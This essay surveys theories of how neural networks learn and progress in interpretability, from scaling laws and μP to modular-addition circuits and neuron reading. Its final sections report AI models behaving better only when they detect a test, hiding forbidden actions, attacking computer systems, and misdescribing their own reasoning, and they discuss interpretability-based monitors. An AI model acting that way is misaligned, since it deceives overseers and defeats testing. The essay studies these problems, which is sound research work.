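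Proponents of physics-style theories of how networks learn cite five kinds of evidence. Some networks are simple enough to solve exactly, and very large networks become simpler to analyze as their size approaches infinity. Researchers have also found laws by experiment and developed a theory of the settings that developers choose before training. Finally, differently trained networks often end up alike.

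### An exactly solvable network

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the ReLU step, so each layer only multiplies and adds. A stack of such layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, and the network would do badly at any hard task. Its training is still complicated, because the weights in different layers multiply one another.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the case of two layers of weights. Suppose the network learns the properties of living things from their names. The correlations between names and properties can be split into independent patterns, each with its own strength σ. A strong pattern might separate plants from animals, and a weak one might separate two kinds of fish.

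For a single pattern, let $a$ be the weight in the first layer and $b$ the weight in the second. The network represents the pattern with strength $s=ab$, and training should raise $s$ to σ. The loss is $\frac12(\sigma-ab)^2$, so gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b(\sigma-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a(\sigma-ab)$$

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the step size. If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

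$$\tau\frac{ds}{dt}=2s(\sigma-s)$$

The same equation describes a population growing towards the most that its food supply can support. Growth is slow at first, because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight and both are small. It is fastest at half strength and then slows again. Starting from $s_0$, the pattern reaches half strength at

$$t=\frac{\tau}{2\sigma}\ln\left(\frac{\sigma}{s_0}-1\right)$$

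With $s_0=0.01$, a pattern of strength 4 takes about 0.75τ to reach half its final strength, and a pattern of strength 1 takes about 2.3τ. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached only 4% of its final strength. The network therefore learns the strong pattern first, and its loss falls in steps with plateaus between them. This ordering comes from depth, because with only one layer of weights both patterns would reach half strength at about 0.69τ. Smaller starting weights widen the gap between the two times, which become 1.9τ and 6.9τ if $s_0$ is one millionth.

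Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items whose 1,000 features came from a simulated family tree with five levels of branching. The formula assumes specially arranged starting weights, but it also worked well for linear networks that started from small random weights. It even approximated networks with a nonlinear step reasonably well, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the task. Other researchers have since found that nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

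This explains a trained network exhaustively. At any moment, a theorist can list everything the network has learned and how well it has learned it. But this is possible only because a linear network can learn nothing except correlations. Simon and colleagues say that theorists have solved some special cases of fully nonlinear networks but have no general framework for them.

### Infinitely wide networks

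Physicists derive the ideal gas law by supposing that a gas has infinitely many molecules, and the law works for a bottle of gas. Deep learning theorists similarly let a network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, go to infinity. The result depends on how they scale the network's output.

Take a network with one layer of $n$ neurons, and let its output be the sum of the neurons' contributions divided by some factor. Before training, the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about $\sqrt n$ in size. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ therefore looks natural. Training, however, moves the neurons in a coordinated way, so the changes add up. If each contribution changes by δ, the output changes by

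$$\frac{n\delta}{\sqrt n}=\sqrt n\,\delta$$

To change the output by 1, each contribution has to change by only $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and 0.001 for a million. At infinite width, the network learns its task while every neuron keeps responding to the same random features it started with. Theorists call this "lazy" training.

If theorists divide by $n$ instead, changing every neuron by δ changes the output by δ, so each neuron has to change noticeably for the network to learn, however many neurons there are. The features therefore adapt to the data, which is why they call this training "rich". The output starts near zero but soon moves away from it during training.

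Finite networks behave in similar ways. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. A researcher inspecting the larger network's neurons could learn something about the smaller network in the first case, but would find mostly random weights in the second.

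The lazy limit is much easier to analyse because the network's output depends almost linearly on its weights. Theorists can calculate how a training step on one example changes the output on any other, and use this to predict the average error on new data. These predictions often overestimate the error of real networks, which learn useful features and so need less data. Lazy training may still be a fair description of fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished language model a little further.

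Theorists treat the rich limit with a mean-field theory, which tracks the population of neurons rather than individual ones. Mean-field theories of magnets failed near the critical temperature, where fluctuations matter, and those of wide networks could fail in a similar way. Many theorists assume that they do not. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis, but they acknowledge that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. It holds that a real network approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model's grid approximates the atmosphere, and that a coarser grid only makes the result worse. The hypothesis would be false if finite size gave networks some general advantage that they could not get in another way.

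### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The most practical result of this work concerns the learning rate, the step size η in gradient descent. Training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too large and wastes computing power if it is too small. Developers can't afford to try many values on a very large model, so they would like to find the best value on a small one and reuse it.

This fails with the usual settings. In an experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for an image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten as its width rose from 256 to 8,192. Training the widest network at the narrowest one's best rate gave very bad results or didn't converge. This is again because training changes neurons in a coordinated way. In a simple two-layer example, one step with a fixed learning rate changes the output by an amount proportional to the width, so the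 step has 32 times the effect on a network 32 times as wide.

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this. It scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate with the width, so that a step should change the activations by about the same amount in every network. The scaling rules come from the rich limit. With μP, the same learning rate was best at every width in the image experiment. The researchers then tuned a language model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 350 million, which beat the published results for BERT-large, a model of that size. The tuning took as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also used settings from a model with 40 million parameters to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size. That tuning took 7% as much compute as the training.

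*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls μP a notable achievement of modern theory, and developers have adopted it. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that use variants of μP. It also notes that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that the model uses μP.

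But the theory does not explain why μP works so well, because it shows that the best learning rate approaches a limit as the width grows, but not how quickly. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how quick the approach has to be. Suppose that the loss of a network of width $n$ is about $n^{-\alpha}$ above the infinite-width value, and that its best learning rate differs from the limit by about $n^{-\beta}$. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the learning rate raises the loss by about the square of that error, or $n^{-2\beta}$. Tuning a small model beats tuning a large one directly only if this increase shrinks faster than $n^{-\alpha}$, which requires $\beta>\alpha/2$.

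The theory doesn't guarantee that the best learning rate for a narrow network will also be best for a wider one. In one artificial task, the rate that was best up to a width of 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks, even with μP. For real language models, Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that a few directions of change in the weights account for most of the fall in loss, behave alike at nearly every width, and largely determine the best learning rate.

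Kosson and colleagues found a more basic problem with μP, which assumes a particular relation between a layer's inputs, weights and updates. In their experiments, this relation held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, a routine procedure that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, kept the updates comparable across widths. They argue that μP mainly keeps the early steps small, and that developers could get most of its benefit by starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually.

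Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, reached a different conclusion. They split μP into four changes to a standard recipe and tested all 16 combinations on language models. Nearly all the benefit came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. This result is compatible with that of Kosson and colleagues, because the standard recipe already included the middle-layer scaling they examined and the weight decay scaling they recommend.

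μP is therefore a successful prediction from a theory whose assumptions mostly fail. So was Kohn and Sham's approximation in chemistry, until chemists found out why it worked. Until theorists do the same for μP, its success is good evidence that training has simple regularities and weaker evidence that the theory of infinite width describes them correctly.

### Scaling laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported the best-known laws of deep learning in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's loss depends mostly on its overall scale and only slightly on details such as its shape. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their results, the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$ and of the amount of training data $D$:

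$$L\propto N^{-0.076},\qquad L\propto D^{-0.095}$$

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5%, as long as nothing else limits the model's performance, and doubling the data lowers it by 6%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters or 1,500 times as much data.

No model can predict text perfectly, so later versions of the law include a floor below which the loss can't fall. This makes the fitted exponents larger, because they describe only the part of the loss above the floor. Different researchers have also fitted different exponents for Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022.

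Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which scientists also discovered by measurement and explained only later. Their list leaves out regularities that new observations contradicted. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun followed a simple numerical rule. The rule predicted the distance of Uranus almost exactly but failed for Neptune, and most astronomers now regard it as a coincidence. Scaling laws rest on far more data, but they too could fail at untested scales. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as open questions where the power laws come from and when they break down.

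Theorists can derive scaling laws in simplified models. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each word from the one before it, using word frequencies that follow Zipf's law. The paper calculates how the model's error falls as its width increases, and experiments on real text closely match the result. A theory of language models would also have to explain how they use longer contexts.

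Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, take that step. In their theory, more data helps mainly because it lets a model use words from further back. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. A model trained on $D$ tokens can measure correlations only to within about $D^{-1/2}$, because of random variation in the sample. It can therefore use context back to a distance

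$$n^*\approx D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$ when the reader knows the previous $n$ tokens. Putting the two together, the part of the loss above the floor should fall as

$$D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written children's stories, the team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Both exponents agree with the measured losses over most of the range the team tested, and the team did not adjust any number to make them fit.

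Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained networks, because there are far too many possible contexts to measure it by counting words. Networks of several designs gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The tests covered only small models that could use a few tens of tokens of context. Cagnetta and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the theory holds for contexts of 100,000 tokens or more and training sets of trillions of tokens.

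Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a rival explanation, in which the exponent is one third for almost any data and the data affects only the constants that multiply the power laws. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with an exponential formula called softmax. As its predictions become more confident, the slopes of the loss shrink, which slows learning in a way that produces this exponent. The percentages in the table follow from the exponents. The first is a share of the whole loss, and the others are shares of the part above the floor.

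| Source of the exponent for data | Exponent | Fall in loss when the data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's fit, without a floor | 0.095 | 6% |
| Chinchilla models, original fit | 0.28 | 18% |
| Chinchilla models, later fit | 0.37 | 23% |
| Theory based on text statistics, TinyStories | 0.185 | 12% |
| Theory based on text statistics, Wikipedia | 0.141 | 9% |
| Theory based on softmax | 0.333 | 21% |

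One third lies between the two estimates for Chinchilla, but those estimates are too far apart to single it out. There is better support from inside the models, in their attention heads, which select which earlier tokens to use. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that the scores in some of these heads grow during training as a power law with an exponent close to one third.

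The two theories may describe different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited only by the amount of text, whereas Liu and Gore's theory is about a single pass through a huge dataset, where more data also means more training steps. A good test would be to train models in a single pass on texts with very different statistics, since Liu and Gore expect the exponent to stay the same. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. Physicists can predict the critical exponents of magnets.

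### Step size and curvature

A network's loss is like a landscape with one dimension for each parameter, and gradient descent moves downhill in it. Drawing on Parisi's work on complicated energy landscapes, Ganguli argues that training is unlikely to get stuck in a shallow dip when there are many dimensions, because the ground at the bottom of a dip has to rise in every direction. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance that all of them rise would be about one in $10^{30}$, and a large network has billions of directions. The directions in a real network are not independent, and Ganguli says only that this idea may be a large part of the explanation.

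Theorists can say more about how steep the valleys are. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\frac12hx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom and $h$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent replaces $x$ with

$$x-\eta hx=(1-\eta h)x$$

The walker's distance from the minimum shrinks at every step if the curvature $h$ is less than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, but if $h$ is greater, the walker overshoots by more each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 21, every step multiplies the walker's displacement from the minimum by −1.1, so after 20 steps it is almost seven times as far away.

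Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks train right at this threshold, in a regime they called the edge of stability. They trained three kinds of network to classify images, using the whole dataset for every step. The largest curvature rose until it reached $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above that value, whatever learning rate they chose.

Alex Damian and colleagues explained the following year why training does not blow up there. Suppose the valley gets narrower along a second direction $y$, so that the loss is $\frac12h(y)x^2$. The slope along $y$ is then $\frac12h'(y)x^2$, where $h'$ is the rate at which the curvature increases with $y$. While the walker is near the bottom of the valley, $x$ is small and this slope is negligible. Once the curvature passes $2/\eta$, the swings in $x$ grow, the slope along $y$ grows with them, and gradient descent moves $y$ towards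 the wider part of the valley. The curvature then falls below the threshold, and the swings die down.

Cohen and colleagues have since shown that the network's path, averaged over the swings, is the one it would take with tiny steps and an added penalty on curvature. Their equations closely match the paths of realistic networks. The learning rate therefore affects where a network ends up as well as how fast it gets there. But theorists have only partly extended the result to the training of large models, which uses small batches of data and more elaborate methods than plain gradient descent. No one can explain quantitatively why the curvature of a realistic network rises.

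### Objections to learning mechanics

Researchers have worked on theories of neural networks for decades, and some people think they would have found a good one by now if they could. Simon and colleagues reply that the most informative networks are only a few years old, that experiments on them are quick, that people from many other fields have joined the work, and that major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop. This reply has the same weakness as Christiano's "eventually", since it could excuse any length of failure. But they also list ten open questions, including how to predict scaling exponents, and expect a theory to answer them within the next decade, so it will count against their view if most are still open in 2036.

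Another objection is that theorists understand only very simple networks, and that language models are far too complicated. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off. They expect "local theories" of particular components to be useful sooner, and give as examples μP and improved training methods that theory helped to inspire. But researchers still use training methods they don't fully understand. An open question for Simon and colleagues is why methods such as Adam and Muon, which adjust the step for different weights, consistently train language models better than plain gradient descent does.

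Some critics think the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues want both, and list a theory of natural data among their open questions. The lack of a theory of data seems to be the most serious gap. The calculations about infinite width and the edge of stability would be much the same for a network trained on legal contracts as for one trained on chess games. Cagnetta and colleagues do start from real text, but they reduce it to two exponents.

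Sceptics also complain, largely correctly, that the programme has produced few practical results and that most of its theories explain things experimenters had already found. Researchers discovered scaling laws and the edge of stability by experiment. μP is the main exception, and a simple model of two linear layers is enough to suggest much of it. But it is normal for a theory to begin by explaining known facts. The BCS theory of superconductivity began that way, and physicists took it seriously because it also gave numbers that experimenters could check. By that standard, the prediction of the exponents for TinyStories and Wikipedia is a promising start.

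### Averages and individual networks

The most important criticism for the track-record argument is that even a completely successful aggregate theory would not reveal the algorithm inside a particular network. One of the best-established findings of learning mechanics illustrates this. When a network learns to sort pictures into classes, the activations in its last hidden layer form tight clusters, one for each class, with centres all equally far apart. The centres form an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Theorists have explained this shape as the arrangement that minimises the loss when training includes a little weight decay. But the shape is the same whether the pictures show tumours or road signs, and it doesn't indicate how the network recognises either.

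Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics is "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". They add psychology, the study of a model's personality and goals, to their comparison with physics and biology, and place it farthest from learning mechanics. They hope learning mechanics will show interpretability researchers when their assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, but it has done little of this so far.

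The evidence therefore supports a partial theory of how training behaves in aggregate. Some of it also coarsely describes individual networks, since the curvature of the loss settles near $2/\eta$ within a single training run. Theorists can say everything that a network has learned only in special cases such as deep linear networks. The results make it more plausible that physics is a good model for questions about averages, but they add little to the case that anyone could explain all the learned structure in a large model.

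## How far particular trained networks have been explained

The best-known success in reading an algorithm out of a trained network involves modular addition. This is how hours add on a clock, where nine plus five makes two because the count starts again after twelve. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do modular addition with 113 in place of twelve, and worked out how the networks get their answers.

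### Adding by rotation

The network first places each number on a circle. For a number $a$ it computes $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, where $\omega=2\pi f/113$ and the whole number $f$, the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step goes. It then combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b$$

$$\sin\omega(a+b)=\sin\omega a\cos\omega b+\cos\omega a\sin\omega b$$

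This amounts to turning through one angle and then the other. Finally, it gives every candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

which is 1 for the right answer and less for any other.

One circle would give the right answer only a tiny lead. With $f=1$, the right answer scores 1 and the candidates on either side of it score 0.9985. If the network adds the scores from a second circle with $f=40$, the right answer gets 2 and the best wrong one gets 1.91, so the lead grows from 0.0015 to 0.09. Trained networks use between three and eight frequencies.

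Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and in the activations. They also removed chosen frequencies from the computation, and the network's performance fell when the algorithm used those frequencies. Networks trained on this task show "grokking", in which they memorise the training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then improve abruptly. By tracking the algorithm inside the network, Nanda and colleagues showed that it forms gradually while the network still fails on new sums, which they could not have learned from the outputs. The abrupt improvement comes when training removes the memorised answers.

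Even for networks trained on modular addition, nobody has shown that the explanation is complete. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) divides such a network into a trigonometric algorithm and memorised answers, but it only hypothesises that nothing else matters to the loss.

### What later researchers changed

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues soon found that some networks do modular addition differently. They called the original method the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network simply adds the two points on the circle as if they were arrows, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) sets out. A little trigonometry shows what this gives:

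$$2\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The sum can be read from the line the combined arrow lies on, but the arrow's length depends on the difference between the inputs. When the two numbers are almost opposite each other on a circle, their arrows nearly cancel and the network has to rely on its other circles. Changing the training settings can switch a network from one method to the other, and some networks use both at once. A correct explanation of one network can therefore be wrong for another that learned the same task from the same data.

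Attempts to generalise the result have had mixed success. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation idea to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of a list. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained in the same way on rearrangements and found a different algorithm, based on sorting the possible answers into groups.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, the pizza and the grouping method are versions of one strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In a network, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of similar candidates,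 and a few frequencies together leave only one.

They also prove how many frequencies are enough. By their formula, if a network adding modulo 113 used six randomly chosen frequencies, there would be at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer scored less than nine-tenths of the right answer's score. For a modulus ten times as large, eight frequencies would be enough. This fits the small numbers of frequencies in trained networks. However, the unifying account is less detailed than the ones it unifies, because it describes the strategy but not how a given network carries it out.

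The most encouraging correction concerns networks that learn modular multiplication. When researchers looked for waves in these networks, they found every frequency at once, so the algorithm seemed messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had been looking at the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Multiplying 2 by 6 then amounts to adding their places in that list, 2 and 3, and reading off the fifth entry, which is 5. This is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the numbers are arranged by their place in such a list, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be doing addition on a circle.

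For about three years after the addition result, a small network looked irregular because nobody had described it in suitable variables. Mathematicians already understood multiplication well enough to know which variables to try, but nobody has a comparable understanding of most of what a language model does.

### AlgZoo

A clock explanation describes a network's algorithm and shows why it usually gets its sums right, but ARC would also want to derive how often the network gets them wrong. ARC built *AlgZoo* because it thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It contains four families of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each family trained on a simple task. ARC has spent longest on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

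| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's hand-made version | Does ARC understand the trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with extra neurons | No |

ARC scores an explanation in two ways. One is the surprise accounting it applied to the circuit of logic gates. For the ten-parameter network, ARC had to check the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, which adds 14 bits. Comparing coefficients in four regions of the plane adds 4 more. In each of the other two regions, the coefficients are nearly equal, to one part in 2,048, which adds 11 bits per region and brings the total to 40. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to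 the weights. It finds it plausible that 40 bits meets this standard, because training probably had to bring the nearly equal coefficients into balance.

The other score compares how closely the explanation and sampling estimate the true accuracy with the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat because one run of the 432-parameter network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. A laptop can do 10,000 runs in well under a second, which gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To match that, ARC would have to derive the 95.3% figure from the weights just as precisely, with no more arithmetic.

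ARC explained the smallest network by checking every region separately. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so ARC also used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter network. The result roughly matched sampling. Neither method is enough for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for meaningful features in it instead.

Two of the network's 16 neurons together track the largest number so far, which always equals their sum. At each step, the first holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and the second holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or 0 if it is not larger. Given 2, 5 and 3, the pair holds 0 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 5 and 0. A third neuron holds the largest number so far minus the latest input. Two more compute the same difference, but each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum. This is useful because if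 leaving a number out lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest.

ARC used this idea to design a network by hand that gets 99% of cases right. But the hand-made network has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the trained network. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have too many strong connections to separate out in this way. ARC's descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and it has no account of how the approximation errors build up. It therefore cannot derive the trained network's accuracy, even though it knows what several of the parts do.

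ARC says that matching sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, would be a major research breakthrough. Later in 2026, Christiano still described this as yet to be achieved.

### Circuits in language models

Researchers who study language models usually set a looser standard. They pick one behaviour and look for a circuit, a small part of the model that produces it. In 2022 a team led by Kevin Wang explained how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and the team did not try to explain the model's other layers.

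In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new models that would be easier to explain. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then cut the model down to the smallest circuit that still reached a fixed loss. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

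In one task, the model must close a quoted string in a computer program with the right mark, single or double, and a person can follow every step of how it does this. An early layer has one neuron that detects any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find where the quotation began, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

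To test a circuit, the team replaced all activity outside it with averages over the general training text, and the model could still do the task. Gao describes the limits of this result in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Neurons picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of explanation that researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker tests. The models are also small, and Gao's team found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights.

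Anthropic's circuit tracing, also from 2025, works on models that people use. Researchers train a second network to imitate some of the model's layers using millions of features, few of which are active at any moment. They can then graph how the features influence one another on a given prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the standard method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the mechanism the researchers found.

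Much is left unexplained. When Anthropic replaced the original layers of a small research model with the imitation, its most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time. To make a graph match the real model on a particular prompt, researchers add the imitation's mistakes back in as unexplained error terms. They also take as given which tokens the attention heads use. Even so, Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In Gao's view, circuit tracing gives up some rigour so that it can be used on the largest models.

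### Reading single neurons

Both methods are based on the premise that ordinary neurons are hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an early image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons mixes unrelated features in the same neurons.

Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026. Cammarata led an OpenAI project that in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% have one main function when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of functions can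 be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

The essay presents a working hypothesis, and Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives it some support. Single neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The steering result matters more because a neuron can respond to something without directly controlling it. Jonas and Kording's transistors responded to the brightness of a pixel but had no direct role in producing it. A neuron's label therefore means little until someone has changed the neuron and seen the expected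 effect.

If Cammarata is right, researchers can skip untangling features, which has taken much of the field's effort. They would still have to explain how the neurons work together. ARC knows to a good approximation what five neurons in its 432-parameter network compute, but that has not been enough to explain the network as a whole.

### Ambitious and pragmatic researchers

Nanda, whose team explained a network trained on modular addition, now leads a group at Google DeepMind that has given up on complete explanation as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by the group in December 2025, says that its members were disappointed by their own and others' progress on reverse-engineering networks.

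One reason was the group's experience with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The group spent the first half of 2024 trying to reduce the error in this rewriting, but the error showed no sign of disappearing, and the group could not say what reducing it was good for. The group also tested the method on practical tasks. It was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal, but simpler methods were better for finding or changing a concept that researchers could already name.

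The group also lists obstacles to any method. If researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, so the experiment may not show what the disabled part was doing. Models now work through long sequences of written reasoning and use other software, which makes the process to be explained much longer. Training the largest models to be interpretable from the start seems too expensive.

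In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after, Nanda illustrates the alternative with an example from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it. The model then behaved badly about 8% of the time. Nanda argues that ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing to this result, and that a very incomplete understanding was enough.

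Gao replies that such methods may stop working without warning. Someone who changes a program's settings until an error disappears, without finding the cause, does not know when it will return. Future models may also differ greatly from present ones, and knowledge of why a method works is more likely to carry over. Gao expects to learn more by fully interpreting a model the size of GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's GPT series, and then applying the lessons to GPT-2. Gao admits that fully understanding networks "might not even be possible", but argues that the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

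The two sides disagree more about what to work on over the next few years than about existing results. Google DeepMind does not rule out that ambitious methods could succeed with more time, but it wants research to produce useful results within about ten years, and especially values results within two to five. Christiano's view is closer to Gao's. He considers ambitious interpretability similar to ARC's own work, though less likely to succeed.

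Anthropic's team moved to the pragmatic side during 2026. Lindsey attributes the change partly to the difficulty of a complete account and partly to more urgent work. The team increasingly has to investigate real incidents in which Claude models attacked computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and the cause often depends on what was happening inside the model. A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

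The team is having more success translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using the method found cases in which the model took a situation to be a test without saying so. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, however, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other means. Each description also reports only what the activations represent at one moment, and does not show how the model's behaviour follows from its parts. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not reliable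 enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Slow progress as evidence

The largest network in *AlgZoo* that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost 90 billion times as many. If the size of the largest network understood this well doubled every year, closing the gap would take about 36 years. This is strong evidence that people cannot explain large models in practice with present methods, so it looks risky for any plan to depend on having such explanations soon, unless computers can take over most of the work.

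Slow progress in explaining trained networks is much weaker evidence that explanations do not exist than that finding them takes an impractical amount of work. We would expect slow progress if there were no explanations, but also if they existed and were hard to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 50% confident that every network has an explanation, and thinks researchers would be stuck by now with 90% probability if so and with certainty if not. Learning that researchers are stuck should lower that confidence only to 47%. Now suppose the question is whether explanations can be found with a practical amount of work, and that the chance of being stuck is 40% if they can and 95% if they can't. The same news should then lower confidence from 50% to 30%.

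The teams that changed course cite deadlines and present-day problems as well as technical difficulty, so their decisions are weak evidence that networks can't be explained in principle. The persistent error of sparse autoencoders is more relevant, because it could mean that part of what a network does is not made of separable features. But modular multiplication also seemed to lack a simple description until someone changed the variables, so the error may only show that researchers are dividing networks into the wrong parts.

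Some of the successes are weaker evidence for optimism than they seem, for a similar reason. Nanda and colleagues chose a task whose mathematics people already knew, and Gao's team trained its models to be easy to explain. These results show that gradient descent can produce networks with readable algorithms, but not how common such algorithms are in models trained only to perform well. For explanations to satisfy a human reader, something like the Principle of Explanatory Optimism must also be true, and none of these experiments tests it for concepts that people don't already have.

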